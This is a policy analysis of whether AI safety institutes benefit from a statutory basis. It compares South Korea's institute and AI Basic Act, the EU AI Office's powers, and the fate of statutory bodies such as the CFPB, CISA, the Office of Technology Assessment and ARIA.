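In May 2024, the month Seoul hosted an international AI summit, South Korea's science minister announced that the government would open an AI safety institute, as Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reported. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory, would host it, and the government needed no new law to set it up. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 with Kim Myuhng-joo as its first director, according to The Korea Times (2024).

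The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 deals with the institute. According to a summary published in Vietnam, the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), the science minister "may establish" the institute and the government "may provide funding" for it. On that wording, Article 12 permits an institute but does not require one, so a minister who closed it would not be breaking the article. Two less detailed accounts make the article sound stronger. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an American translation, says in its introduction that the law "establishes" an institute, and ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critique from an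 American technology think tank, uses the same verb.

Article 11, in similar wording, lets the minister designate an AI Policy Center to support the government's planning, but *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) found in July that the centre still did not exist. The safety institute exists because the government opened it before there was an Act.

Article 12 lists six tasks:

- identifying and analysing risks;
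- policy research;
- studying standards and methods for evaluating safety;
- research on safety technology and its standardisation;
- international cooperation;
- support for the safe operation of AI systems.

The list is broad enough to cover testing models, which the institute does, but it does not specify which models to test or when. ITIF wanted the Assembly to authorise evaluations of systems already in use and to have the institute monitor incidents and publish its findings. Officials settled much of the rest themselves. The draft decree for carrying out the Act covered the designation and operation of the institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*.

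The Act also puts safety duties on developers of "high-performance" AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes these as the first such requirements set by any country. The draft decree set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same as in Biden's executive order. The institute does not enforce these duties. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the science minister is responsible for both enforcing the Act and running the institute. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer, and the ministry promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

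### Six evaluators and five servers

In September 2026, nearly two years after it opened, the institute had six people doing technical evaluations of AI models. Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the National Assembly, obtained the figure from the ministry and the institute, and 김 (2026) reported it for ZDNet Korea in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. The six test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around its safeguards. They have five servers with the specialised chips needed for this work, two of them rented from a private company. Lee's office said this was too little to test the largest models properly.

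The South Korean institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won, about $6 million. The same documents list the British institute's budget as 121.6 billion won, nearly fourteen times as much, and its staff as about 200, more than 100 of them technical. Japan's institute had 31 staff and planned to reach 60 by the end of the year. It is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which has its own statute. These comparisons are rough, since the documents put the American centre's budget at 23.2 billion won, about $15 million, although Congress allowed it only $10 million for fiscal 2026. They also list the centre's staff as 34, which is also the number of new AI posts in the administration's request for 2027.

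Even allowing for errors of that size, the South Korean institute is small. Its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, told ZDNet Korea that Britain was the furthest ahead in evaluation and that his institute was working to catch up. It will not catch up quickly under the government's present plans. For 2027, the science ministry proposed more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won for AI safety and trust, only part of which would go to the institute, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

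Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the president's party, said the institute's position as an affiliate of ETRI made it harder to hire specialists and to evaluate models independently. Eight months after the Act took effect, he called on the Assembly to amend it to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over its staff. Of the five things a statute can settle, the Act covers the institute's mission fairly well. It permits the institute to exist and receive funding but requires neither, and it hardly addresses staffing or powers over companies.

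The Assembly can change the Act quickly. The contents list published by KLRI (2026), a state institute that translates Korean laws, records amendments in October 2025 and January 2026, both before the Act took effect. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that members introduced nine more bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. None of the bills that 안 describes would give the institute its own budget. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the president's AI council decided in November that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. That decision is consistent with Lee Jeong-heon's proposal, though the council did not endorse the proposal.

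### How the European AI Office got its powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office within its digital department by a decision of 24 January 2024. By then, negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act, but the European Parliament had not yet given its final approval. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave the office most of its work.

Article 3 of the Act defines the office as a function of the Commission and refers back to the January decision. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models (broadly, foundation models) and requires it to entrust that work to the office. A later Commission could therefore rename the office or reorganise it, much as Andy Burnham reorganised the British institute, but it would need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states' governments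 to give the powers away or remove them from the law.

The Act arranges the powers roughly in order of severity:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information about a model.
- Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this and can request access to the model, including its source code.
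- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is one of the grounds.

Lee compares South Korea's fines with a European maximum of €35 million, but that figure is the European Act's limit for banned uses of AI. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit under Article 101 would be €600 million. This is a serious sum even for a large company, and it makes Article 92 a real power of access, which the South Korean Act lacks.

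Article 92 still falls short of the pre-release evaluation that the British and American institutes do by agreement, because it does not entitle the office to see every new model before the public does. The office needs a reason to investigate, must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and has to explain its request for access. These limits are sensible for a body that can impose large fines, but they make the power better suited to investigating a model that is already causing concern than to checking each one before release. A company that withheld a new model from a British-style institute would not automatically have broken this law.

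### The timetable and the attempts to change it

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the first date. For its first two and a half years, the office therefore could not fine a developer of a general-purpose model. The British institute needed only the companies' consent, so it could start testing within months.

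In spring 2025, the US government objected to the code of practice, a document explaining how developers can comply with the Act. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused to move the August date.

The European Commission made further concessions in November 2025, when it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package would delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, until as late as December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. It would not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. Lee notes that the EU's Act has faced delays despite its gradual timetable.

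It would also have enlarged the AI Office's role. The office would have supervised AI systems built by the same company that made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms. The Act had mostly left this work to national authorities. The change was part of a political effort to make the Act less burdensome. The Commission presented central supervision as a simplification, since a company would deal with one authority instead of as many as 27.

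### What the office did while it waited

The European Commission expected its AI Office to employ about 140 people, and in 2025 it reported more than 125 staff. The office grew fairly fast for part of a large bureaucracy. Its staff include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so the total cannot be compared directly with South Korea's six evaluators. In 2024 the Commission appointed Lucilla Sioli, one of its own senior officials, to lead the office. The AI Act gives the office no budget of its own and no special rules on pay, so it competes for researchers under the EU's general staff regulations.

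The EU's AI Office planned to buy some of its technical capacity from contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluations, covering risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can start sooner than new civil servants and may know the latest methods better. But the office will still need its own staff who can judge whether a contractor's tests are any good.

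Much of the early work was writing rather than testing, because the Act set deadlines for rules and guidance. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must meet the underlying duties whether or not it signs. This is the clearest difference the law has made so far, since a company that declined to cooperate with the British institute in the same month would have had no such duties.

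The enforcement powers were four months old in early December 2026, too new to judge. Article 92 does not oblige the office to announce an evaluation, and the Act's confidentiality rules would keep some of the results private, so a lack of public results is weak evidence about whether the office has carried out any evaluations.

The Mythos 5.1 episode, which came a month after the fines became available, is not much evidence about the AI Office either. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which like the British institute did not get the model, is separate from the AI Office and cannot use Article 92. Its testers therefore still relied on a company's cooperation, even though the EU system includes compulsory powers.

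### How much the two cases can prove

The law does not seem to have sped up hiring in South Korea, and in Europe it gave the staff many duties besides testing. Britain, with no statute, has far more evaluators than South Korea. British ministers decided early to spend heavily and South Korean ministers did not, so the difference is not evidence that a statute keeps an institute small. The comparison shows that a legislature can name an institute without giving it the means to do the work, which is also the main weakness of the Senate bill in Washington.

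Neither body has faced a government that came to power opposed to its work. Yoon Suk Yeol was president when the South Korean institute opened. The Assembly impeached him within weeks, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election of June 2025. The institute survived the change of government and, unlike the American centre, had continuity in 2026. Kim Myuhng-joo was still its director that November, when 김 (2026) interviewed him for *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* before the institute's second anniversary.

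The Act probably does not explain this stability. Article 12 did not take effect until more than seven months after the election, and even then it permitted the institute but did not require it. The new government did not object to the institute. Lee Jae-myung's party also controlled the Assembly, so he could probably have changed the Act.

The European office has had an even easier time politically, since Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission throughout the office's existence. The Trump administration dislikes European regulation of American technology companies, but it cannot close a European office. Its pressure affects the companies and how willing the Commission is to use the office's powers. A future Commission hostile to the office would find the AI Act hard to repeal, because it would need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. It could much more easily leave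 posts empty and open no investigations.

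## How well statutes have protected other public bodies

Neither the South Korean institute nor the European AI Office has faced a government that wanted to close it, but several older bodies with their own acts have. In the United States, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by about a third and tried to dismantle the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In Britain, ministers announced the abolition of the Audit Commission in 2010 and of NHS England in 2025. All five bodies had firmer legal standing than the American and British AI institutes have now, but each still lost staff or money.

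### The Office of Technology Assessment

Of the five, the Office of Technology Assessment did the work most like an AI institute's. Congress created it in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 to give members unbiased advice on new technology. By 1995 it had 143 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million. Republicans had just won both chambers after promising to cut congressional staff, and they did not need to repeal the act to close the office. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, the appropriation for fiscal 1996 gave the office enough money to close down, and Congress has given it none since.

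Congress never repealed the act, so the office still exists in law and, in theory, needs only money to be revived. House appropriators included $6 million for it in their fiscal 2020 bill, but the compromise with the Senate provided nothing, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. Negotiators gave the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, an extra $40 million, partly to hire more scientific staff.

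The GAO had by then taken over some of the work. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counted 16 technology assessments by the GAO between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 the GAO opened a new science office and planned to expand its staff of analysts from 49 to 140. The same Congressional Research Service report mentions a study of Congress's need for scientific advice, which did not evaluate reopening the old office because Congress had been building up the GAO instead. An authorization that survives for thirty years without funding is not worth much. The old office's staff had left by the end of 1995, and anyone reviving it would have had to recruit from nothing.

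Nobody could have stopped this in court, because Congress is free not to fund something it has authorized. Congress could have done the same to the AI institute under the Senate's 2024 bill, which authorized no money for it.

### The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

In November 2018, Trump signed the act that created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency defends federal networks and helps the companies that run power grids, pipelines and similar systems. The act gave it a director whom the Senate must confirm and named its main divisions, but it set no minimum number of staff.

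For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut CISA from about 3,732 funded positions to 2,649, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Budget Plan to Cut Nearly 1000 Jobs at Cyber Agency CISA* gives the figures as 3,292 and 2,324, probably because budget documents count positions and full-time equivalents separately. The White House said it wanted to remove "weaponized rot". Disinformation programmes were among those facing the largest proposed cuts.

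Congress had to approve that budget, but resignations did not need its approval. Hundreds of people had already left when the administration published its detailed request in May 2025. A year later, the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). A loss of that size leaves the agency with about as many staff as in the 2026 request, or slightly fewer.

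Many of the people who left would be hard to replace. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, pressed the agency's acting director about the losses. Those who left were mainly senior career officials, according to his office's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026).

The administration's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed a further cut of up to $707 million and 766 jobs. But by May 2026 the acting director had told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. Former officials and people in the industry worried that the agency could not cope with hacking by advanced AI models. The wording of the 2018 act did not change throughout this period. If the hiring goes ahead, the agency will have regained some staff because the administration needed them.

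### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to supervise banks, lenders and debt collectors, and tried unusually hard to protect it. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so it does not depend on a yearly appropriation. The act also gave the director a five-year term and allowed the president to remove the director only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal in 2020. A fixed term for the director of the AI centre might therefore do little to stop a president from replacing the director.

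Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025. He halted much of its work, and officials planned to dismiss about 90% of its staff. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the staff, sued along with other groups. Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. It forbids mass dismissals that would stop the bureau from carrying out its legal duties, and allows individual dismissals only for poor performance or misconduct. Jackson thought the plaintiffs would probably show that the executive cannot by itself eliminate an agency that Congress has required to exist, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026).

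In August 2025 a three-judge appeals panel threw out the injunction by two votes to one, partly because it held that employees' complaints about losing their jobs belonged in the separate system for federal employment disputes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump’s Bid to Dismantle CFPB*, Judge Cornelia Pillard argued in dissent that the injunction kept the bureau from being destroyed before the courts had decided whether destroying it was legal. The full appeals court set the panel's decision aside in December. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025) notes that the court left in place the existing interim limits on both sides.

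The full court heard the case in February 2026 but has not decided how far a president can shrink an agency without Congress. In June it refused to let Vought begin a smaller round of dismissals and sent that question back to Jackson. In July the bureau and the union jointly asked Jackson to wait until the Senate had voted on Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for director. Jackson agreed and left the injunction in force, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026). If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, the two sides must tell Jackson the next day whether they want to keep waiting.

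The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination as CFPB director on a party-line vote in September, according to Williams (2026), in *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*. In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging senators to confirm him, in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

The courts also protected the bureau's source of money, though not the amount. Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, reported in September that a federal judge had found the administration's attempt to stop the funding unlawful and unconstitutional, and that two other judges had made similar rulings. But in July 2025 Congress had lowered the cap on that funding from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%. The new cap came to $466.8 million for fiscal 2026, less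 than the $526.4 million the bureau had budgeted for pay alone the year before.

### What the injunction saved

The most useful evidence on staff is the *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026), which the bureau's deputy director wrote in March 2026 and the bureau filed in court. It lists 1,723 authorized permanent posts in fiscal 2025 and 1,174 people on board in fiscal 2026. The bureau therefore had almost a third fewer people than posts while under an injunction against mass dismissals. That shortfall is about as large as the loss at CISA, where no such order applied, but the comparison is rough because some of the bureau's posts were probably vacant to begin with.

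Employees had several reasons to leave. Vought closed the regional offices and gave up the headquarters, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB’s Return-to-Office Plan Sets Stage for Resignation Wave*. NOTUS's *Diminished But Still Alive* reported that about 450 employees who lived elsewhere received notices in the summer of 2026 to work in Washington. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee website said the new headquarters had room for only about 550 people. The March plan would keep 556, so the two figures are probably connected. The bureau has said it will not relocate employees until the Senate confirms Johnson.

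The departures also undermined the argument for dismissals. Gradler had called it "mathematically impossible" to stay within the new funding limit without cutting staff. But by July the bureau's chief financial officer was telling the court that the bureau could keep its current staff indefinitely, partly because so many people had already left.

The injunction did not protect the bureau's work either. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Reshuffles Senior Officials in Prelude to Vought’s Exit* reported that Vought's officials dropped dozens of cases, cut the number of examinations and replaced in-person visits to banks with virtual ones. Judges are reluctant to tell an agency which companies to investigate, and Jackson's order did not do so.

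Still, the lawsuit saved many jobs. Cutting the authorized staff by 90% would have left around 170 people. About 1,100 were still there in July 2026, and the administration's revised plan would keep more than three times as many people as its original plan. Vought's officials had to justify the revised plan by explaining how the remaining staff would carry out each duty in the act.

Their explanation shows that specific wording protects jobs better than broad wording. Congress ordered the bureau to have an office of financial education and a unit that answers consumers' complaints. The plan would keep 9 of 11 people in the education office and 81 of 116 in the complaints unit. Congress also gave the bureau supervision and enforcement, but in broader language that leaves the director to decide how much of each to do. The plan would keep 77 of 350 people in supervision and 50 of 137 in enforcement.

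Naming an office in an act does not by itself protect it from cuts. The bureau's office for minority and women inclusion, which the law also requires, would shrink from 14 people to two, and Gradler thought one could perform its legal duties. His authority for all these cuts came from a clause in the act that lets the director "fix the number of" employees, which Congress wrote on the assumption that the director would want the bureau to work.

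### Two British abolitions

British ministers with a majority can usually abolish a statutory body, but they need an act of Parliament, which takes time. The Audit Commission, which Parliament created in 1982, appointed the auditors of English councils and inspected the councils' performance. Eric Pickles, the communities secretary, announced in August 2010 that he would abolish it. Parliament did not pass the necessary act until January 2014, and the commission closed at the end of March 2015, more than four and a half years after the announcement.

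Most of the commission's roughly 2,000 staff left long before then. Ministers had stopped its main programme of council inspections in 2010 without legislation. In 2012 the commission handed its remaining audit work to private firms, and about 700 auditors moved with it, more than a year before Parliament voted to close the commission. In its last years, it mainly managed contracts.

The delay had some value. MPs examined a draft bill, councils always had an auditor, and the government found new homes for the commission's other duties, such as writing the code that auditors follow. But the delay did not keep the commission's expertise together, and a public audit body takes longer to rebuild than to break up. By 2023 English councils' audits were so late that only about 1% met the deadline for the previous year's accounts, though the commission's closure was only one cause of that backlog.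 In 2025 ministers introduced a bill that would create a new Local Audit Office.

Parliament set up NHS England, a much larger body, in a 2012 act to run the health service at some distance from ministers. Keir Starmer announced in March 2025 that he would abolish it and bring its work into the health department. Ministers expected this to take about two years, mostly because it needed legislation, and planned to cut the two organisations' combined staff by about half.

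Ministers took control of NHS England without waiting for the act. Its chief executive had already announced her departure, and several other senior directors announced theirs in the same week as Starmer's speech. Jim Mackey took over in April, and although the organisation was still legally separate from the department, his main task was to help ministers close it. Staff had to decide whether to apply for jobs elsewhere before half of their colleagues did.

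### Where a statute has force

In these cases, a statute protects a body by requiring a hostile minister or president to get someone else's consent, usually the legislature's and sometimes a court's. It therefore helps against formal abolition and against cuts so deep that the body cannot do what the law requires. It helps less when the law leaves the decision to the person in charge, as it does with staff numbers at the consumer bureau. It does almost nothing to prevent resignations, because officials can resign without anyone else's consent.

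How well a statute protects a public body's funding depends on who controls the money. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment through an appropriations act and reduced the funding available to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by amending the bureau's act. A basis in statute could not protect either body from Congress, because Congress had granted it. The bureau's separate source of funding did protect it from the president, better than a normal authorization would have.

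Somebody also has to bring a lawsuit. The consumer bureau had a union, organisations that relied on its work and a list of specific duties. The American AI institute is small, and in 2024 it had no duty to serve anyone in particular. Companies that wanted their models tested might have had grounds to complain if it closed, but companies that need the administration's goodwill are unlikely to sue.

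Even a good plaintiff may lose. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration dismiss nearly 1,400 employees of the Education Department, which Congress created in 1979, while a challenge continued. The administration also closed most of the US Agency for International Development that summer, although a 1998 act recognises the agency by name. Jackson's injunction is therefore the best result that defenders of a statutory agency could hope for. Another judge might not grant a similar one, and the Supreme Court might not let it stand.

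A statute can give legislators a basis for questioning an agency, but they have to use it. Dodd-Frank requires the consumer bureau's director to appear before Congress twice a year. Vought first testified as acting director in July 2026, about seventeen months after he took the job, according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026). Senators wrote letters in the meantime. The requirement that the Senate confirm these agencies' heads has also been disappointing, because presidents can leave an acting head in charge for a long time. CISA and the consumer bureau both still had acting heads in the summer of 2026.

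### The US institute under the 2024 bills

If negotiators had put the Senate's 2024 bill into the annual defence act, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, NIST would have had 90 days, until 23 March 2025, to establish the institute. Most of that period fell after Trump took office, so his appointees would have been legally obliged to set up a body called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The House's 2024 bill had no deadline and depended on Congress providing money, so under that bill they could have delayed setting it up.

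The table takes the main changes of 2025 in order.

| Change in 2025 | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order | Untouched, but the institute would have had duties of its own | Untouched, but the centre's duties would depend on money |
| The director leaves | Untouched | Untouched |
| NIST dismisses recent hires | Untouched, unless nobody remained to do the work | Untouched |
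| Howard Lutnick renames the institute | Forbidden without a new act | Forbidden without a new act |
| The mission narrows to "demonstrable risks" | Untouched | Limited by a duty to support research on longer-term safety |
| The centre starts opposing foreign regulation | Untouched | Untouched |
| The White House removes diversity and misinformation from NIST's guide to AI risks | Partly required by Ted Cruz's directive | Untouched |
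| Published tests turn mostly to Chinese models | Untouched | Untouched, though Congress would get a yearly summary of goals and budget |

The only clear prohibition is on changing the name, and an administration can partly get around it. In September 2025 Trump told the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, although Congress has fixed its legal name. Lutnick could have done the same with the AI Safety Institute, keeping the statutory name on contracts and other formal documents. Under the House bill he might have seen no need to, because the name of its Center for AI Advancement and Reliability already omitted the word "safety".

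The House bill would have had slightly more effect on the mission. Besides setting general aims, it required the under secretary to support research on assessing and reducing AI safety risks "across timescales", in the wording of the Future of Life Institute's comparison. An official who funded only research on already demonstrable dangers would arguably have broken that duty. But the bill set no amount, so one modest grant for research on future risks might have satisfied it, much as one employee might satisfy a duty at the consumer bureau.

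The Senate bill required the institute to coordinate with its counterparts abroad on research and testing standards. That would not have stopped Lutnick from asking it to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation. The institute might still have contacted the same foreign officials about a joint test one week and about their own laws the next, as the centre can now.

Cruz's directive shows that a statute can impose the change that supporters of a statutory basis fear. It would have bound agencies before Trump took office, and it would have been harder to undo than the Action Plan's similar instruction to NIST. A later president who wanted NIST to advise on bias could withdraw the plan, but would have needed Congress to repeal the directive.

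The bills would have made it harder to close an institute, but not much harder to dismiss its staff. A court could have found that an institute with no employees violated the Senate bill, but a judge would have had very little basis for deciding how many testers were needed to "support" red-teaming.

The House bill's yearly summary would probably have made the most practical difference. The under secretary would have had to send the first summary to two committees about three months after the president's budget request of 2026. Members who began asking in August 2026 why certain safety reports had stopped could have compared the centre's stated goals with what it had published. They would still have had no right to see unpublished results.

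These conclusions also hold for the period as a whole. Trump kept the institute, so the Senate bill's main benefit, protection against closure, would have gone unused. Neither bill addressed the kind of losses that did occur.

### The British renaming and transfer

Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025 and dropped bias from its subjects through a written statement, without a debate. If he had needed a bill to change the name, opponents could have asked him in debate why he was dropping bias. Most ministers would have avoided that debate by keeping the name and changing the institute's emphasis.

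How much a statute would have hindered the move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 depends on how Parliament had drafted it. British acts often give a function to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any minister with that title, so one can take over from another without new legislation. A Secretary of State does not normally head the Cabinet Office, so moving a statutory function there would probably have needed a formal order. Parliament can annul most orders of this kind but seldom does. Andy Burnham would have faced some extra paperwork and perhaps a delay of a few weeks.

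An independent statutory body would have kept more, because such bodies keep their boards, staff and legal identity when the department responsible for them changes. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public money for research and has its own act, moved to the new science department in 2023 without being rebuilt. Dunlop pointed out that Burnham's reorganisation mostly returned functions to where they had been before that department existed. A body with its own staff and premises can cope with such changes more easily than a directorate can, though it would still have had to adjust to new ministers.

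### A shield or a target

Supporters of a statute can fairly reply that this test sets the wrong standard, because a statute, like fire insurance, is worth having even if it isn't needed most years. The AI institutes have been lucky with their governments, but the consumer bureau's staff faced a plan to dismiss nine in ten of them. The bureau's act gave them a defence they would otherwise have lacked, and about 1,100 people were still employed there seventeen months later.

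Statutory protection can also delay a closure until political control changes. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the bureau has survived long enough for them to hold hearings on it and argue about its funding. An institute that a minister closes quickly will be gone by the next election. Its testers will have joined AI companies, and their successors would have to rebuild relationships with developers and relearn much of the unpublished knowledge of how to run a good test. The experience of the Audit Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that this takes years, if it happens at all.

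The best counterargument is that a statute might have made the American institute more vulnerable in early 2025. "AI safety" was an unpopular phrase in the new administration, and Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris in February. Lutnick could defend the institute to colleagues by renaming it and saying it now stood for innovation. If Congress had passed the Senate bill two months earlier, he would have inherited a body with "Safety" in its name, created by a law Biden signed as he left office. Lutnick could not have closed it, but he could have left its posts empty and moved its work elsewhere in NIST.

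A minister who can change a body can sometimes protect it by doing so, and a rigid statute takes away that option. The Trump administration also targeted CISA and the consumer bureau, which officials described as "weaponized", even though both were established by statute.

But neither of those agencies has a provocative word in its name. Officials objected to their work on disinformation and their treatment of banks, and would have done so under any name. The AI institute had a much smaller record to attack. The administration also wanted somebody to test Chinese models and check whether AI could help make weapons, and would have wanted that in March 2025 whatever the institute was called. A statutory "Safety Institute" would probably have had a worse year than the real one, with a smaller budget and perhaps a secondary title, but probably would not have been destroyed.

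The danger is also easy to avoid, since the House sponsors had already left the word out of their centre's name and Todd Young was willing to do the same. The argument about the target is therefore an objection only to one word in one bill, and a drafter could remove that word while keeping the deadline, the permanence and the duty to report to Congress.

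## What a statute costs in speed and flexibility

Legislation takes time to pass, and the finished law limits what a body can do. The delay would matter very little to the American and British institutes because they can keep testing models while a bill goes through. The limits are a more serious objection, but most of their harm is predicted rather than observed, and careful drafting could avoid much of it. The most useful British example is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. Its 2022 act protects it from closure and still leaves it unusually free, though somewhat less accountable.

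### The time it takes to get a law

The British, American and South Korean institutes did not have to wait for a legislature. The British institute was testing unreleased models less than eight months after its predecessor, the taskforce, started work. The American institute reached its first testing agreements about ten months after it was announced, and South Korea's opened six months after the science minister announced it.

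The European AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models about 30 months after its creation in January 2024. The other three bodies still cannot fine anyone, so it is partly unfair to conclude from this delay that legislation is slow.

A government can avoid waiting for a statute by opening an institute first and legislating afterwards, as South Korea did. Two other countries have been considering a statute since 2024 without passing one, and their institutes have continued testing. No one has shown that the unfinished legislation delayed any tests.

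A pending bill has other drawbacks. It takes up officials' time and gives opponents a text to amend, as Ted Cruz did in 2024 with his directive on bias. But the White House can issue similar instructions by itself, so an institute without a bill faces that risk too.

### ARIA's four years from announcement to funding

The delay is much longer when a body cannot exist until its act passes, as with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is loosely modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA. The table gives the main dates. Those up to Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval of an act, come from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022).

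| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Ministers announce the plan | December 2019 |
| They commit £800 million | July 2020 |
| They introduce the bill in the Commons | 2 March 2021 |
| The Commons passes it | 7 June 2021 |
| The Lords first debate it | 2 November 2021 |
| Royal Assent | 24 February 2022 |
| ARIA legally comes into existence | 25 January 2023 |
| First research funding | December 2023 at the earliest |

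The last date is inferred from ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), which records that by December 2025 the agency had committed £475 million "in under two years".

Parliament had the bill for just under 12 months of those four years, and for almost five of those months the bill was waiting for its first debate in the Lords. Ministers took nearly 15 months to introduce the bill and another 11 to set up ARIA after it passed. ARIA then needed about a year to find people and decide what to fund. Even if Parliament had passed the bill in a week, the first funding would still have taken about three years.

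An existing institute would skip most of this because it already has staff, a budget and work under way. ARIA's act contains a schedule that lets ministers transfer staff, property and contracts to the new body. Parliament could use a similar schedule to make the AI Security Institute a statutory body without making it start again.

### What ARIA's act protects and what it leaves open

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) gives the agency (ARIA) three broad functions: to conduct research, to develop and exploit scientific knowledge, and to collect and share it. None of them mentions a particular field of science. ARIA can do this work itself or fund others to do it through grants, loans, investments or prizes. The act also allows it to give particular weight to research that would bring large benefits but is likely to fail.

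ARIA has used this freedom. In 2025–26, without needing legislation, it changed the direction of part of Safeguarded AI, a programme on making AI systems safe, and doubled its investment in a programme on cheaper AI hardware. Its chair wrote that the agency had revised its AI work to keep pace with the technology. A public body can therefore have a basis in statute and still change its plans quickly.

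The act also limits ministers' control to some extent. The chair appoints the chief executive and other executive members, and ministers can block an appointment only on grounds of national security. But ministers appoint the chair and may remove the chair on any ground they consider appropriate.

ARIA has less freedom over pay than its reputation suggests, because ministers must consent to the terms it offers staff. Ministers seem to have approved generous terms. ARIA spent £10.4 million on staff in a year that ended with 86 people on the payroll, or roughly £120,000 each including pensions and other costs.

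As passed, the act excluded ARIA from the regulations on how public bodies award contracts. It also excluded ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for its records. Britain has since replaced the main procurement regulations, and the act no longer contains the exclusion from them, though it still excludes ARIA from the Scottish regulations.

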